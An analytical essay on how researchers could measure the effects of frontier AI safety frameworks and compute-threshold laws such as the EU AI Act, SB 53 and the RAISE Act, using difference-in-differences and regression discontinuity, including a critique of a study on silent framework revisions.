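A company can change the training recipe for a single model and keep everything else the same, but a safety framework covers all of its new models at once. The only models from the same company left for comparison are those it built before adopting the framework.

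## Safety frameworks adopted and revised at different dates

Comparing a company's models before and after it adopted a safety framework controls for traits of the company that stay constant, such as its owner's nationality, but not for other changes over the same period, and in AI a great deal changes within a year. Because companies adopted their frameworks at different dates, those still without one might show how an adopter's models would have changed without a framework.

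### Three waves of adoption

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It developed the policy with METR, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), and METR published a broader proposal for such policies later that month. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. Four days later, at the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies pledged to publish frameworks. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the pledge, gives the deadline as the next AI summit, in France.

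*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of the frameworks. The dates of the first versions show how closely companies kept to the deadline.

| First version | Company |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| 17 June 2024 | Naver |
| 2 July 2024 | Magic |
| 3–17 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft), Cohere, Nvidia |

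The Paris summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025. Six companies published safety frameworks in the nine days up to its close, and Nvidia published one six days later. In December 2025, METR still counted the same twelve companies as having published frameworks. Ten of them had signed the commitments made in Seoul. The other six original signatories (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu, now called Z.ai) were not on METR's list.

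### Comparing changes instead of levels

Difference-in-differences takes the change in the adopters' average outcome and subtracts the change in the non-adopters' average over the same period. Suppose adopters' models refuse 70% of harmful requests before the frameworks and 85% after, while the other companies' models go from 50% to 60%. The estimated effect is 15 − 10 = 5 percentage points. Comparing changes removes the 20-point gap that existed at the start, which comparing scorecards at a single date can't do.

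*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) sets out the two assumptions behind this subtraction. The first, parallel trends, is that the adopters' average would have changed by the same amount as the non-adopters' if nobody had adopted anything. Adopters can start out more careful than the rest, but they can't already be improving faster. The second, no anticipation, is that a practice has no effect before its official start.

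With staggered adoption, a company can serve as a comparison until it adopts the practice itself. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) uses this design to study software developers at one company who began using AI in different months. The early adopters were already completing nearly two standard deviations more code changes than their colleagues. The study therefore compares each developer with their own earlier months, then subtracts the change among developers whose use of AI stayed the same in those months.

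The quantity to estimate needs two dates, because an effect may depend both on when a company adopted and on how long ago that was. Roth and colleagues write the average effect at time t on the group that adopted at time g as

ATT(g, t) = E[Y_t(g) − Y_t(∞) | G = g]

Here Y_t(g) is a company's outcome at time t if it adopted a framework at time g, Y_t(∞) is its outcome at time t if it never adopted one, and G is the date it actually adopted. ATT(2023, 2025) is the average effect in 2025 on the companies that adopted in 2023. Nobody observes Y_t(∞) for those companies, but under parallel trends a researcher can estimate the effect by taking the change in their average outcome from the last period before adoption to time t, and subtracting the average change over the same period among companies that still had no framework at time t.

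### When early adopters serve as controls

For years, economists mostly used a shortcut, the two-way fixed-effects regression. It gives every company its own baseline and every year its own common shift, then fits a single number, β, for the effect of having the practice:

Y_it = α_i + φ_t + βD_it + ε_it

D_it is 1 if company i has the practice in year t and 0 if not, and ε_it is noise. With two periods and one adoption date, β equals the difference-in-differences estimate. With several adoption dates, β can have the wrong sign.

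In a hypothetical example, two companies' safety scores would each rise by 3 points a year without a framework. A framework adds 2 points in the first year and 8 in the second, perhaps because staff need time to build the tests.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, which adopts in year 2 | 60 | 65 | 74 |
| Late, which adopts in year 3 | 40 | 43 | 48 |

The framework's effect is 2 points for Early in year 2, 8 for Early in year 3 and 2 for Late in year 3, an average of 4. But the regression gives β = −1, which makes the framework appear harmful.

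The regression averages two comparisons. Between years 1 and 2, Early gains 5 points and Late, still without a framework, gains 3. The difference of 2 is correct. Between years 2 and 3, Late adopts a framework and gains 5 points, while Early gains 9 because the benefit of its own framework grows from 2 points to 8. The regression uses Early as the control here and gets 5 − 9 = −4. The average of 2 and −4 is −1. The regression gives Early's 8-point benefit a weight of −½, so a larger benefit in year 3 would lower the estimate further.

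Economists call the second comparison "forbidden". Adding a third company that never adopts, with scores of 50, 53 and 56, raises β only to 2, because the regression then gives the 8-point effect no weight. The newer methods that Roth and colleagues review compare adopters only with companies that don't yet have the practice. In this example, they recover the three effects of 2, 8 and 2 exactly.

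### Why the twelve companies are a poor fit

Avoiding forbidden comparisons solves an arithmetic problem, but the adoption dates still limit which companies can serve as controls and for how long. Companies that hadn't yet adopted a framework were available as controls only until February 2025. After that, the only companies without one were those that never published one, and several of them are Chinese. A researcher could compare Anthropic with later adopters for about 17 months, and Google DeepMind for less than nine.

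Each of the first five dates also has only one adopter. In autumn 2023 Anthropic would be the single treated company, so a permutation test couldn't reach the 5% level and the usual standard errors would be far too small. *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (Alvarez and Ferman, 2023) offers a method that allows staggered dates and uses the untreated units to estimate how noisy the treated ones are. But it needs many untreated units, and their noise must either match that of the treated units or differ in a way the researcher can model.

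The February 2025 wave looks more promising because it includes seven adopters and its date depended mostly on the diplomatic calendar. A company that publishes because a summit is coming is less likely to be reacting to a scare over its own latest model. But because the seven share a date, anything else that changed in the industry that month affected all of them. Roth and colleagues recommend clustering observations that were assigned to treatment together. Since one pledge in Seoul set the deadline for most of these companies, they may be closer to a single treated unit than to seven.

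The pledge also gave its signatories nearly nine months' notice. A company that expects to publish a framework in February probably starts building its dangerous-capability tests the previous autumn, so its "before" period already contains part of the effect. The study of software developers illustrates this problem with simulated data. Output jumps visibly when developers are lined up by the month each first used AI, but it rises gradually when they are lined up by the date of the company's AI mandate, because they acted on the mandate after different delays. Anyone studying frameworks would have to use publication dates, because outsiders don't know when each company changed its practices.

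Companies also learn from one another. Anthropic's policy and METR's proposal were public from September 2023, so any developer could copy the tests without adopting a framework. This spillover makes the controls look more like the adopters. The frameworks also differ, so an average effect of "having a framework" would combine the effects of different policies. METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of the twelve frameworks and thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine. Cohere's framework concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

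Researchers usually check for parallel trends by testing whether the groups moved together before adoption. Roth and colleagues warn that this check often has low power, so a researcher can easily miss a difference in trends large enough to matter. Anthropic released its first public model only six months before its policy, which leaves very little earlier data to check. Roth and colleagues also describe a more cautious approach, which assumes that the trends diverge no more after adoption than they did before it, and reports a range of effects. With so few early models, that range would probably be very wide.

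### Finding an outcome to follow

Nobody appears to have published a difference-in-differences study of safety frameworks. Besides the adoption dates, a likely reason is that nobody has measured an outcome in the same way from 2022 or 2023 onwards. The public safety trackers are too new. Researchers could run today's tests on old models, but only if the developer still offers those models or has released their weights.

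The Foundation Model Transparency Index, probably the longest series on the companies themselves, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Only six companies appear in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

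An estimate from this index would be fragile, as a rough calculation shows. Amazon and Meta both published frameworks between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Amazon's score fell by 2 points and Meta's by 29, an average fall of 15.5. The apparent effect of a framework would depend on which other companies this average was compared with.

| Comparison | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 | Apparent effect of a framework |
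|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no framework | −37 | +21.5 |
| IBM, no framework | at least +10 | −25.5 or lower |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, frameworks since 2023 | −9.5 on average | −6 |

The figure for IBM's gain is a minimum, because IBM scored 95 in 2025 and no company scored above 85 in 2024. The last row is a forbidden comparison. The first two rows are permissible comparisons, but their results differ by at least 47 points. Neither IBM nor Mistral is a convincing control for Amazon and Meta, because IBM sells mainly to businesses and Mistral sharply cut its disclosures.

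The index also changed between editions. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged in 2025, and 55 were new. A scoring change that affects every company equally would cancel out when companies are compared, but the way Wan and colleagues gathered information changed for only some companies. Every company submitted its own report in 2024. Amazon, Meta, IBM and OpenAI did so again in 2025, but Wan and colleagues had to search for public information on Anthropic and Mistral. They found that companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so Mistral's score may have fallen partly because it didn't submit one.

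Like the AI Safety Index, the transparency index is partly circular, because companies score higher on one indicator if they disclose their risk thresholds, which many frameworks contain.

A narrower outcome would be whether each new model came with a safety report. Model releases have dates, and a researcher could check old ones against archived web pages. In 2025, only four of Wan and colleagues' 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated their flagship model's risks before release and published the results with it. AI21 Labs and IBM have no framework on METR's list, while Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI have frameworks but didn't meet this reporting standard. A record of reports across releases could show whether companies publish more of them after promising to, but not whether the reports lead to safer models.

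### What happens to a framework after adoption

The standard staggered design also assumes that adoption is binary and permanent. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers updated their frameworks in 2025, adding sections on subjects like harmful manipulation. Seven of the twelve companies have published at least two labelled versions, and Anthropic has published nine. A researcher needs to know whether a company's framework contains the same commitments in 2026 as it did in 2023 before estimating its effect.

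Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, traced these changes and asked whether readers could learn about them from the companies' own explanations. The study compares twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies. It counts as a commitment any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly. Zhu matched each commitment in the older version to its counterpart in the newer one and looked for commitments that appeared only in the newer version, which produced 710 entries.

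A change counts as material if it affects a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Rewording that improves the text without changing its force doesn't count. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would learn of each material change and its direction.

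Meta's older framework, for example, said it would not release a model at the "high" risk level, while the newer one allows release with safeguards. Zhu coded this change as announced because Meta's changelog states it. Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to every twelve, but its changelog mentions only "adjusting the update cadence", so that change was partially announced. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling outside research and government access to test its models, but its revised framework keeps only a clause that leaves outside evaluation to its discretion. That change was silent because none of the changelog's twelve items mentions it.

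Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account of the changes that could be checked. The strict rate counts both partially announced and unannounced changes as unidentified, while the lenient rate counts only unannounced changes.

| Company and versions | New version | Form of account | Material changes | Unidentified, strict | Unidentified, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% |
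| OpenAI beta to 2 | April 2025 | itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | February 2026 | itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% |
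| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | July 2026 | narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Of the 392 material changes, 252 (64%) went unidentified on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. The other four pairs are from xAI, which published no account of any revision, so Zhu left them out of the rate. Counting their 88 material changes as unidentified would raise the strict rate to 71%.

The rates also depend on how the researcher counts changes, because a changelog that describes changes by theme looks worse if each theme is split into many commitments. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the document, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

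Zhu also found that 75% of traced changes (230 of 306, across all twelve pairs) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. This doesn't necessarily mean that the frameworks became weaker overall. The 306 exclude 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. Including these lowers the share to a little under half of all material changes. The count also gives a trivial change the same weight as the loss of a promise to pause development. Zhu's rule was to code a change that went in both directions as a weakening, but the share is still 70% without those changes.

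### Seven of 56 arrangements

Companies explain their revisions in itemised changelogs or narrative announcements. In Zhu's data, 61% of changes went unidentified in the five itemised accounts and 70% in the three narrative ones, a gap of 8.5 points before rounding.

The comparison covers 392 changes, but the changes in one revision share an author, a changelog and a deadline, so the permutation test shuffles the labels among the eight revisions. The three "narrative" labels can be assigned in 56 ways. Seven of these, including the real one, give a gap of at least 8.5 points, so the one-sided p-value is 7/56, or 0.13. Only the two most extreme assignments, with gaps of about 12 points or more, would pass a 5% test. Zhu therefore treats the difference between the two forms as not established.

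Companies' accounts of their revisions tended to have fewer unidentified changes when they listed more separate items. The rank correlation was −0.58, but with only eight revisions it would need to reach about 0.74 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Even a significant correlation would not show that itemised changelogs inform readers better, because companies choose the form of the account and may choose a narrative for the revisions that are hardest to summarise.

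Anthropic has published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, for five of its revisions, though not for the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions in full and found five material changes. Readers with only the written summaries would have missed two of them.

Zhu also claims that companies are less likely to identify changes that weaken a commitment than changes that strengthen one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings went unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The p-value of 0.022 was calculated as if every change were independent, so it is too small. The gap is in the direction Zhu claims in seven of the eight revisions. If each direction were a coin toss, at least seven would go that way 3.5% of the time. But two companies contribute two revisions each. Combining those leaves five of six companies with a gap in that direction,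 and the probability rises to 11%. The pattern is suggestive, but six companies are too few to provide much stronger evidence.

### One author and several Claude models

These figures all depend on judgements about what counts as an announcement. Zhu, who held the hypothesis being tested, also wrote the coding rules and made the final decisions. A version of Anthropic's model Claude helped with the first pass. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot-check of 45 led to one correction.

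Three independent re-runs by the same model differed from Zhu's codes on 249 entries, and Zhu re-examined them all. After this and a further blind check, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The lenient rate is therefore much less certain than its margin of error (26% to 35%) suggests. The p-value for the comparison between narrative and itemised accounts also changed, from 0.07 to 0.23 and then to 0.13, although the documents stayed the same.

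Two other Claude models separately coded a sample of 50 entries. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. On whether the company had announced them, agreement beyond chance was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, requires at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced. If partially announced changes count as announced, the gap between weakenings and strengthenings nearly disappears, with 33% and 30% respectively going unannounced.

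Zhu acknowledges that no other human coded anything. The second coders and the model that did the first pass come from the same developer, which is one of the companies under study. Kim and colleagues found that strong language models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among several Claude models is weaker evidence than agreement among several people. Zhu has released the documents, codes and coding instructions, so a second human coder could repeat the exercise fairly easily.

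### Before and after SB 53

California's SB 53 offers a possible test of whether a legal duty makes companies explain their revisions better. Since 1 January 2026, it has required large developers that materially modify their frameworks to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu split the eight revisions at that date, with three before it and five after. On the strict reading, 60% of changes went unidentified in the earlier revisions (92 of 153) and 67% in the later ones (160 of 239).

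Zhu says that so few revisions cannot support a causal claim, but notes that the duty "coincided with no reduction in silence". The rise is not statistically significant under the same permutation test. Of the 56 ways to choose three "before" revisions, 11 give an increase at least as large, so the one-sided p-value is 20%. Even if the law had helped, a fall would have been significant only if it was about 12 points or more.

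The two groups also contain different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revisions in both. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%, so the average share of changes they left unidentified fell by about 8 points after the law took effect. The overall rise comes partly from Microsoft, Meta and Naver, whose only revisions with an account came after that date.

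The comparison also leaves out Anthropic's four redlined revisions of 2026, which readers could check in full. The law shouldn't be credited with those, since Anthropic published its first redline in May 2025. The 67% also excludes xAI's June 2026 revision, which made 44 material changes of which Zhu could find no account.

The 1 January date also doesn't cleanly separate frameworks influenced by the law from those that weren't. Companies knew the law was coming, and both Anthropic and xAI published new framework documents in the last two weeks of December 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, also requires signatories to attach a changelog to each update explaining how and why the framework changed. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two sets of rules.

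Zhu concludes that both sets of rules require the wrong document. A company can justify a revision at length without listing what it changed, and for about a third of material changes, the companies' accounts gave only a general class of commitment or left out the direction of the change. Zhu proposes a duty to list every material change and its direction, which a redline would largely satisfy. This argument is reasonable. It rests on the wording of the rules and a count of what readers could find out, so it doesn't depend on the before-and-after comparison.

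The study measures what outsiders can see rather than what companies do, so it doesn't show whether such a list would make companies keep their commitments. Zhu also has no comparable figure for other regulated industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

To estimate the law's effect with difference-in-differences, a researcher would need companies that the law doesn't cover and that revised their frameworks both before and after it took effect. Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have revised theirs both before and after that date, and all three are the kind of large developer the law is meant to cover.

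## Legal thresholds in Europe and California

Companies choose whether to adopt a voluntary framework, but a law can apply to every model above a fixed threshold. A model just above the threshold should be similar to one just below it except for the legal duties, so comparing the two might show what the duties achieve. The EU, California and New York all base their thresholds on the amount of computation used in training, and the two states also use the developer's revenue.

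### The lines and what they trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities don't pose such a risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

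California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers by compute, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment replaced this with California's revenue threshold.

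| Law | Line | Main duties added | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 2 August 2025 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations | publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53 | also $500 million revenue | publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments for each new model | 1 January 2026 |
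| RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | as in California, but report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| RAISE Act | also $500 million revenue | as in California, plus file a disclosure statement with the state | 1 January 2027 |

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million under the EU's AI Act, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed other parts of the Act but left these dates unchanged, the National Law Review notes. In California, penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

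### How a cut-off can reveal an effect

Regression discontinuity, the method for studying such thresholds, compares units just above and just below a cut-off that decides who is treated. Suppose a university gives a scholarship to every applicant who scores at least 80 on an entrance exam. Scholarship holders will probably get better grades than other students, but they were stronger applicants to begin with. Applicants who scored 79 and 81 differ by only a question or two, so a clear gap between their later grades is good evidence of the scholarship's effect.

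The exam score is the "running variable", the quantity that decides who is treated. If X is the running variable, c the cut-off and Y the outcome, the effect at the cut-off is

τ = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

The effect at the cut-off is the average outcome as scores approach 80 from above, minus the average as they approach it from below. Few applicants score almost exactly 80, so the researcher chooses a range, say 70 to 90, and fits one straight line to applicants below the cut-off and another to those above. If the lower line predicts a later grade of 61 at a score of 80 and the upper line predicts 66, the estimated effect is 5 points. A wider range includes more applicants but relies more on the assumption that outcomes change linearly with score on each side of the cut-off. The estimate applies only to applicants near the cut-off, whatever the range.

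The comparison fails if applicants can control their scores precisely. If anyone with 79 could get a paper regraded, the most determined would move above the line, and the two sides would no longer be alike. Researchers check for this by counting units on each side, since a pile-up just above 80 and a gap just below would suggest sorting. This density check needs plenty of data. If ten units near a cut-off were equally likely to land on either side, a split of eight to two or more uneven would happen 11% of the time, so only nine to one or ten to zero would be significant at the 5% level.

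A second version of the method suits small samples better. The researcher picks a window so narrow that chance plausibly decides which side a unit lands on, then shuffles the labels within it, as in the permutation test. This version doesn't require fitting lines, but it does require enough units in the window to shuffle and a good argument that their position there is close to random.

### Counting the models near the lines

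The research group Epoch AI estimates the training compute of notable models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports Epoch's count for May 2026. Three models were above 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5), and about fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26.

Three models are hardly enough to fit a line, and two of them come from the same company. The small-window version is little better. If the fifteen models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, four or five of them used at least half of 10^26 operations. A window from half to twice the cut-off would then contain about five models below the cut-off and at most three above it. Those three come from only two companies, so the clustering problem applies here too. Even if the five models below the cut-off came from five other companies, there would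 be only 21 ways to pick two companies out of seven, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value would be 4.8%.

The count is also almost certainly incomplete. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, used Epoch AI's data from the end of 2024 and found around 20 models above 10^25 operations. The May 2026 figures add up to about 18. A complete count could not have fallen, because a model's training compute can't shrink after its release, and developers released many large models in those 17 months. The two counts may come from different lists, or Epoch AI may have revised its estimates. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months, which would increase the sample there.

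The $500 million revenue threshold has some advantages, since accountants measure revenue and few companies would turn away customers to stay below it. But it matters only to a company that has also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, paired that amount of compute with a training cost of at least $100 million. A well-funded startup could spend that much with little revenue, but the two companies in the May 2026 count, OpenAI and xAI, both project revenues in the billions, so neither is below the revenue threshold.

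### Compute is estimated

The scholarship example works because the university knows every score. Outsiders rarely know how much compute a model used, and even the EU's regulator relies on developers' estimates. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* says that developers may calculate the figure from their hardware use or from the model's architecture, as long as it is accurate to within 30%. A model that took 1.4 × 10^25 operations could appear in its developer's records as 0.98 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

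Errors like this shrink the apparent effect. Suppose a law raises a model's safety score by 10 points, and a quarter of the models recorded on each side of the threshold belong on the other. The law then applies to three-quarters of the models recorded above the threshold and a quarter of those recorded below it. The gap between the two groups is 10 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 5 points, half the true effect. A researcher can in principle correct for this, but only if they know how often the records are wrong.

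Exemptions and designations cause a similar problem in the EU, because the duties may not apply to some models above the threshold and may apply to some below it. Researchers handle this by dividing the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the share of models with the duties. If the share rises from 10% to 90% and the outcome rises by 8 points, the estimated effect is 8 / 0.8 = 10 points. The division also magnifies the noise, especially when the jump in the share is small.

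### Staying below the line

Developers decide how much compute to use, so in principle they can choose whether a model crosses a legal threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos describe several ways to build a more capable model without crossing one. A developer can train a new model partly on the outputs of an existing one. They suggest regulators should assume this cuts training compute by up to about a factor of ten, which is the gap between the EU's threshold and California's. A developer can also let a model use more compute when answering questions. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount at that stage can usually replace about 99% of the training compute.

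A 2023 US executive order left a fine-tuning loophole because it didn't make clear whether later training counted toward its compute threshold. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both count later training, but not the compute a model uses to answer questions.

These arguments are about what developers could gain, and Pistillo and Villalobos present no case of a developer doing it to avoid a threshold. There appears to be no public evidence that any developer has deliberately kept a model just below either threshold. That isn't strong evidence that it never happens, since outsiders would need accurate compute figures to notice.

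A density check for sorting needs many models close to 10^26 operations, where the cost of training hardly differs between the two sides. Training costs rise with compute, so near the frontier there will be fewer models above almost any line, even without sorting. A check that ignored this would appear to find sorting, because if each of the 18 models in Epoch AI's count were equally likely to fall above or below 10^26 operations, the chance of three or fewer landing above it would be 0.4%.

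The timing of the first releases above 10^26 could also wrongly suggest that developers were waiting for a reporting rule to end. The 2023 executive order required developers to report on models above that threshold, and at the end of 2024 Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model that had crossed it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 came out the following month. Models of this size take months to train and prepare for release, so both companies had almost certainly begun work while the order was in force.

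The largest companies may have little incentive to stay below California's threshold. According to SB 53, the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, so crossing the threshold changes less for them, and a $1 million penalty is small next to the cost of a frontier training run. Sorting around the threshold is therefore less of a concern, but the effect to be measured is also smaller.

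Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms. If lawmakers choose a threshold with particular companies in mind, the companies above and below it may differ in ways unrelated to the legal duties it triggers.

The only EU cut-off that outsiders can observe exactly is based on a model's release date. Models released just before 2 August 2025 have two more years to comply than those released just after. Developers also choose their release dates, and they knew about the deadline a year in advance. They don't all seem to have rushed to beat it, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released GPT-5 in the week after. They had little reason to hurry because the EU could not impose fines for another year.

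### One policy for every model

Even with hundreds of models and perfect compute records, comparing models just above and below the compute threshold could fail to detect a law's effect. Suppose a company has one model at 0.9 × 10^26 operations and another at 1.1 × 10^26. SB 53 requires it to have a safety framework for the larger one. The company writes the framework, hires testers and applies the same procedures to both models, because running two separate systems would be inconvenient. The law has then raised both models' safety scores by, say, 10 points, but the estimated effect at the threshold is zero.

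This spillover seems likely because SB 53's most important duties concern how a company is run. The law requires large developers to describe their internal governance, how they secure unreleased models, and how they respond to incidents. A company that secures one model well can't easily leave a slightly smaller one in the same data centre poorly secured.

A researcher could avoid this spillover by comparing companies instead of models, matching those whose largest model is just above the line with those whose largest is just below it. That leaves a handful of companies, and many of their differences would have nothing to do with the law. For example, a company whose largest model was trained with close to 10^26 operations, while its rivals train far larger ones, has probably fallen behind or specialised.

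California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so from January 2027 a jump at that threshold would reflect both laws together, with no way to tell their effects apart.

### The same model on both sides of a border

Researchers sometimes use a border as a cut-off, comparing towns a few kilometres apart under different laws. Rules for frontier models differ between the EU and the US, and between some American states. CSIS reports that Illinois's recently approved S.B. 315 requires outside evaluation, while California only requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A researcher might compare the two states in the hope of learning what outside evaluation achieves.

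But people in Chicago and Los Angeles use the same model. If Illinois makes a developer pay for an outside evaluation and the evaluators find a flaw, the developer will presumably fix it for Californians too. A comparison of incidents in the two states would then show no effect of the requirement. Reported incidents could still differ if one state collects reports more carefully, and a researcher might mistake that difference for an effect of the requirement.

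The laws also apply across borders. The RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's law may apply even to models that a company never releases publicly. It is therefore hard to find a model that is entirely unaffected by one jurisdiction's law.

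A comparison across a border is more useful when the product differs between the two sides. If developers delay a model in the EU or disable some of its features there, a researcher could measure the delay, though this would show the law's effect on availability rather than on safety. Access can also differ because a government blocks a product, as Italy did with ChatGPT in 2023.

### What researchers have measured

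The International AI Safety Report 2026 judged that it was too early to assess the effects of these rules. That was reasonable at the start of the year, when SB 53 had just taken effect and the EU couldn't yet issue fines. Enforcement is still at an early stage. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

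The broadest search so far for a response covers Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, datasets and demonstration apps. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) collected more than 4.2 million documentation pages, a million discussions and 73 million records of edits. They removed discussions and edits from after 2 September 2026, a month after the EU's power to fine began. They searched for the Act's name, abbreviation and official number, and two people then read every match. Many matches were irrelevant, often because "aia" is also the code for Arosi, a language.

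Only 1,394 documentation pages, or 0.033% of the total, mentioned the Act in a relevant way, along with 41 discussions and 132 edits. About 81% of those pages contained short statements that the project complied or that someone else was responsible for complying. Users alleged violations in 15 discussion threads, but one user had started ten of them.

A low rate of mentions doesn't mean low compliance, because most projects on the site have few or no duties under the Act, and a developer can publish the required documents without naming the law. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues make this point and also note that a page can claim compliance when there is none. They took one snapshot and had no earlier count to compare it with, so the study can't show whether the Act changed anything. It also doesn't sort models by training compute, and the duties it focuses on apply well below the EU's 10^25 FLOP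 threshold.

Two of its examples come closer to observed behaviour. One developer wrote that the Act's rules for general-purpose models did not apply to its model because training had used less than 10^23 operations, the threshold in non-binding Commission guidance. The developer used the threshold to claim an exemption, but the example does not show that it chose its compute to get one. In the other example, the owners of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said they had withdrawn them partly to get ahead of the Act's requirements, though they also said they were tidying up their product range.

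A before-and-after study of Hugging Face seems feasible because the site keeps a history of edits. A researcher could recover each page's text from July 2025 and from a year later, then check for the documents the Act requires rather than for mentions of the Act.

California's official data will be of limited use to researchers. From January 2027 the state will publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents, but it will anonymise and combine them, so researchers will not be able to match incidents to companies. Developers must report incidents only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law encourages reporting below that threshold but does not require it, so the data will not measure incidents the same way on both sides, as a comparison at the threshold requires.

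### A threshold that researchers could use

A more informative threshold would use a running variable that someone other than the developer measures and that the developer can't control precisely. A regulator could run its own secret test of dangerous capabilities and require an outside audit of every model that scores above 70. Developers would know roughly how their models would do, but chance would decide whether a borderline model got 69 or 71. The audit requirement would also have to apply to individual models, so that a developer's audited model could be compared with a similar unaudited one. The regulator would have to record the same outcomes for both.

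SB 53 creates an opportunity for changes like this. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered, and also whether developers can tell before training starts if they will be covered. A secret test would do badly on the second criterion. Knowing in advance is fairer to developers, but it also makes it easier for them to sort themselves around the threshold.

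Detecting even a large effect by comparing models above and below a legal threshold would require about 26 independent models on each side, far more than exist today. A threshold low enough to have that many developers around it would mostly affect companies far from the frontier, and their response may be a poor guide to how OpenAI or Google would respond.

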